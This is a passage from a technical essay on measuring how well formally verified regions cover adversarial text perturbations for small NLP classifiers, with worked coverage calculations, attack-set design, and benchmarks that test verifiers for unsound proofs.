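It makes sense to try a quick attack before attempting a proof. Veriphi, the system that Deshmukh and colleagues built for images, runs a gradient-based attack on the network for up to ten seconds and tries to prove the property only if the attack fails. On 512 images of handwritten digits, this cut the average time from 1.21 seconds to 0.22, a reduction of 82% (the paper reports 85%). The attack disproved the property in 40% of cases.

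Skipping 40% of the proofs can save that much time only if the skipped ones were slow. If the remaining proofs took equally long in both runs, the verifier spent about 2.7 seconds on each case the attack refuted and 0.23 seconds on each of the others. This is plausible, since a verifier can spend a long time looking for a proof that doesn't exist. The saving on text would depend on how many regions an attack can refute.

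For text, the tester could run the network on the attached sentences before searching for vectors with PGD, since this step is even quicker. Each region would then be refuted by a sentence, refuted only by a vector, proved or undecided. Verifiability alone counts every unproved region as the same kind of failure, even though only a refutation by a sentence shows that the network mishandles real text.

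### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester attacks positive sentences and collects 1,000 attacked versions. People judge 900 of them to be still positive. Of these, 250 fall in proved regions, where the network must classify them correctly. It classifies 500 of the other 650 correctly. Of the 100 sentences whose label changed, five fall in proved regions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
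|---|---|---|
| Coverage by proved regions | 250 / 900 | 27.8% |
| Accuracy on all sentences that kept their label | (250 + 500) / 900 | 83.3% |
| Accuracy outside the proved regions | 500 / 650 | 76.9% |
| Share of the attacked sentences in proved regions that have the wrong label | 5 / 255 | 2.0% |

The first three measures are connected:

overall accuracy = coverage + (1 − coverage) × accuracy outside

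Overall accuracy is the best figure for comparing classifiers, because accuracy outside the certified regions also depends on the verifier. Suppose a better verifier certifies more regions for the same classifier, and these contain another 100 of the 900 sentences. The classifier already labelled those sentences correctly, so overall accuracy remains 83.3%. Coverage rises to 38.9%, but accuracy outside the certified regions falls to 400/550, or 72.7%.

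The five sentences with changed labels expose errors in the specification. The proofs correctly guarantee that the network will label them positive, but the regions should not have contained them. The developer could delete the affected regions. If the five sentences lie in two regions that also hold 20 of the 250 correct ones, and no other proved region contains those 20, deleting both regions lowers coverage to 25.6%. Trimming the regions would reduce coverage less, but Casadio and colleagues warn that versions of the unwanted sentence may remain inside. Either way, the developer needs new sentences to test the repair.

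Skipping the label check would distort the accuracy figure too. Suppose the network correctly gives the negative label to 70 of the 95 label-changing sentences outside the proved regions. A tester who assumed that all 1,000 sentences were still positive would count those 70 correct answers as errors and report an accuracy of 78.0%.

The precision of the results depends on how many different source sentences the tester used. If the 900 sentences were independent, the 95% margin of error for coverage would be about 2.9 points. If they were ten versions each of 90 sentences, and all versions of a sentence behaved alike, the margin would be about 9.3 points.

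### Why the attacks must be new

Judging by their published counts, Casadio and colleagues very probably measured coverage with the same sentences they had used to set the limits of the boxes. For the robot questions, they drew boxes around 14,450 letter changes, 12,223 rewordings by Vicuna and 17,340 word changes. These add up to 44,013, exactly the number of sentences in the coverage test. For the medical questions, the three groups add up to 15,530, which is also the number of sentences in the coverage test.

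In all 14 combinations of dataset, encoder and training, coverage was within about three points of verifiability, as we would expect if each sentence lay in its own box.

One of their experiments happens to provide a small test of whether verified boxes contain sentences that weren't used to draw them. Before drawing one set of medical boxes, they removed 587 perturbed sentences whose embeddings were too far from the original, but still counted them when calculating coverage. Marabou verified 73.47% of the boxes. If the remaining 14,943 sentences were spread evenly over the boxes, about 10,979 of them would lie in verified ones. The actual number, counting all 15,530 sentences, was 10,964, so few of the removed sentences seem to have landed in a verified box. Sentences from new attacks might land in one more often, because the removed sentences were unusually distant and the others may not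 have been spread evenly.

A simple calculation shows how much coverage could fall. About 14 vectors, including the original, define each robot box. A new vector from the same distribution would fall outside their range in any one dimension about 13% of the time. If all 30 dimensions varied independently, 1.4% of new vectors would lie inside the box. The true figure is probably much higher, because the dimensions are related, boxes overlap and the rules often make the same change twice. Casadio and colleagues measured 47.67% coverage with newly generated changes, which is some evidence of this, though their figure includes boxes without certificates.

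Kezins and colleagues tested their boxes on new text, and their results show why high coverage isn't enough. The GPT-2 box that contained 83% of the new toxic exchanges also contained roughly half of the 100 harmless ones. Dividing the Llama box into smaller ones increased coverage from 23% to at most 28%, but also let in more harmless text. If the test had included only toxic exchanges, both of the higher coverage figures would have looked like improvements with no drawback.

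### Building the attack set

A varied set needs several groups of sentences because they test different weaknesses.

| Group | Invented example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New changes to sentences that have regions | "Are you a robpt?" | Whether a region contains more than the versions that defined it |
| Changes to sentences without regions | "Is a persn typing this?" | Whether the regions extend to other wordings |
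| Kinds of attack not used to draw the regions | "Are you a robot? The river floods in spring." | Whether coverage depends on the kind of change |
| Rewrites by people | "be honest, is this a bot" | Whether the regions contain text that users might write |
| Near misses from the other class | "Are you a robot engineer?" | Whether the regions contain the wrong text |
| Attacks adapted to the encoder and network | Depends on the system | How bad the results become when someone searches for weaknesses |

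#### Splitting by source sentence

As with data augmentation, the tester should split the source sentences before altering any of them. The first group in the table is a deliberate exception, because it measures how well a region covers its own sentence. The tester should keep that group's results separate from those for unseen sentences.

The difference between the groups may depend on the task. A new wording of the robot question has some chance of falling in a neighbour's region, whereas a new medical question about a rare illness may have no region nearby. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that their verified medical regions leave out many such questions.

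#### Unseen kinds of attack

Testing the regions on kinds of change that weren't used to draw them is also useful. Tamber and colleagues found that training against swapped words or letters gave little protection against inserted text, and regions could have a similar weakness. Adding a sentence about a river to a robot question doesn't change what the user is asking, but it may move the embedding far from the question's region.

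Tamber and colleagues also describe a way to make such insertions. They took sentences from web passages and Wikipedia, and kept those with 30 to 300 characters, at least five words, a verb and a noun. They used separate collections for training and testing. For each text, they made 100 versions by simply inserting a sentence, with the insertions divided evenly between the beginning, middle and end. They made another 100 by having a language model work the sentence into the text.

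A single average can hide large differences between attacks. Suppose certified regions cover 40% of typos and 2% of insertions. A set of 80% typos and 20% insertions would give 32.4% coverage, while a set of 20% typos and 80% insertions would give 9.6%. Reporting coverage separately for each kind of attack lets developers weight the results by how often they expect each one.

#### Near misses and doubtful labels

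Near misses should resemble positive sentences as closely as possible. Random negative messages, such as a request for a recipe, are unlikely to land near a robot question, so testing with them would make the specification look better than it is.

Some sentences will be difficult to label. Casadio and colleagues found "are robot you you a" among the negative training sentences of the robot data, apparently because it is ungrammatical. But one of their rules changes word order, which could turn a positive question into a very similar string. The people who check the labels need a rule for such cases before they start, and sentences they can't agree on should go in a separate group of the benchmark.

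#### Adapted attacks

The usual attack searches for a sentence that keeps its label but that the network misclassifies. The distance d makes two other searches possible. One changes a positive sentence until it lies outside every proved region, which shows how easily a harmless rewording can fall outside the certificates' coverage. The other changes a negative sentence to bring it closer to a proved region until it falls inside. A developer could add both searches to TextAttack as new goals and reuse its existing text changes and search methods.

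An attack that moves a sentence out of the proved regions does harm only if the network also misclassifies that sentence. But a negative sentence inside a proved region always causes a false alarm, so searching for such sentences tests the specification more directly than trying a random collection of negative sentences.

Attacks that fooled the network are not enough to measure coverage. If the proofs are correct, no sentence that kept its true label and fooled this network can lie in a proved region, so coverage would be 0% however good the regions were. The tester can avoid this by storing the final text of failed attempts or by including attacks made against other classifiers.

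The set also becomes less useful once developers use it to correct their systems. If they redraw a region to include a missed sentence, they can no longer use that sentence to test the region. The organisers of an annual benchmark, like the competition, would need to use new attacks each year or keep part of the set private.

### Checking the verifier

Measuring coverage by proved regions assumes the proofs are correct. For most benchmark problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the competition can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of image transformers, and no tool refuted any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

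#### Hidden counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe this case and a way to catch such errors. They chose a random point near the edge of each cube, then trained the network to misclassify that point while resisting PGD elsewhere. These aims conflict, so they required only a small error at the chosen point. They also trained on PGD points from the latest 300 passes through the data, because training only on the newest ones undid earlier progress.

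They kept a problem only if strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, found no counterexample in the cube. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Any proof a verifier reports for one of these cubes must be false.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces groups of numbers with their averages. The two tools used the same library, which made a wrong assumption about how far apart the groups were. Its developers have since corrected it. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for transformers and for a network with a different kind of unit. Agreement between verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

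No tool gave a false proof for plain, fully connected ReLU networks, the type that safeNLP uses. This is somewhat reassuring, but those networks contained only 31 of the hidden counterexamples.

Attacked sentences would probably not reveal this kind of error. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified points. Few sentences would fall in such small areas, so a text benchmark also needs problems with planted counterexamples.

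The original SoundnessBench mixed problems with planted counterexamples and ordinary problems to stop developers from guessing the answers. But in the 2025 competition version, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, every problem has a counterexample, so a tool designed to recognise the benchmark could avoid every penalty by never answering "unsat".

#### Regions known to be safe

A verifier can also be wrong in the other direction, by reporting a counterexample where none exists. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested this with 225 problems whose regions are safe by construction. One construction starts from the formula

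output = t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

For every x between α and β, both ReLUs give 0, so the output is t. If a network first applies this operation to each input, its later layers receive the same numbers throughout the box. The designer can make those layers as large as they like without changing the right answer.

Another construction calculates exactly how large a cube around an input can become before the network gives a wrong label. The designer then tests verifiers on a slightly smaller cube. At 99.9% of the exact size, several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. They also tried cubes slightly larger than the exact size, and a popular verifier gave false proofs because of a bug in how it handled alternatives in the output condition. The developers have fixed that bug too.

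Of the 225 safe problems, α,β-CROWN solved 193, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105. The lower scores are partly due to tools not supporting some of the networks, so they are weak evidence of how the tools would rank on safeNLP.

An extended safeNLP could include problems with both kinds of known answer, using networks with the same 30 inputs and 128 hidden units as the real ones. Networks that small are probably easy enough to analyse exactly. If the problems with known answers looked like the others, a tool could not treat them differently.

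### Why not simply classify the sentence?

One objection to using regions is that once a program has embedded a message to test membership, it could run the network instead, which takes about 4,100 multiplications. Checking the message against the 727 medical boxes that Marabou verified in the filtered experiment could take up to 43,620 comparisons, and would give no label for a message outside the boxes.

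The objection is correct for messages that have already arrived. Casadio and colleagues suggest filtering messages with both the verified regions and the network, so that the network can catch positive messages outside the regions. This combined filter would catch exactly the same messages as the network alone, because a certificate proves that the network labels everything inside the region positive. A message's closeness to known robot questions might be a reason to trust its label, but a program could measure that without a proof.

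Coverage is also a poor estimate of accuracy. In the worked example, certificates guarantee correct answers for 27.8% of the sentences, but the network gets 83.3% right when run. Certificates have the advantage of also applying to sentences that nobody has tried, and coverage of new attacks helps estimate how many of those they reach. However, attackers can go outside a proved region, and a single extra typo might move a sentence out of it.

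When a certified region contains every change a specified attacker can make, a tester can check whether it covers an attack without embedding the sentence. For example, if a proof covers all combinations of listed synonyms, the tester can compare the attacked text with the original word by word, and the certificate applies if each replacement is on the list. An attacker can still break these rules by using an unlisted synonym or inserting a sentence, so testers could use a varied attack set to measure how many realistic attacks stay within the rules, instead of how many embeddings fall inside a box.

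Sentence boxes can't easily offer the same guarantee. Under the letter rules that Casadio and colleagues used, "Are you a robot?" has more than 200 versions with one change. A developer could embed them all and draw a box around them, but could then check every version by running the network on those vectors, without a verifier. Three changes allow over a million combinations, and the developer can't know that the box contains them all without embedding each one, because the proof doesn't cover the encoder. Proofs that start from the word vectors avoid this problem by bounding everything the network does afterwards.
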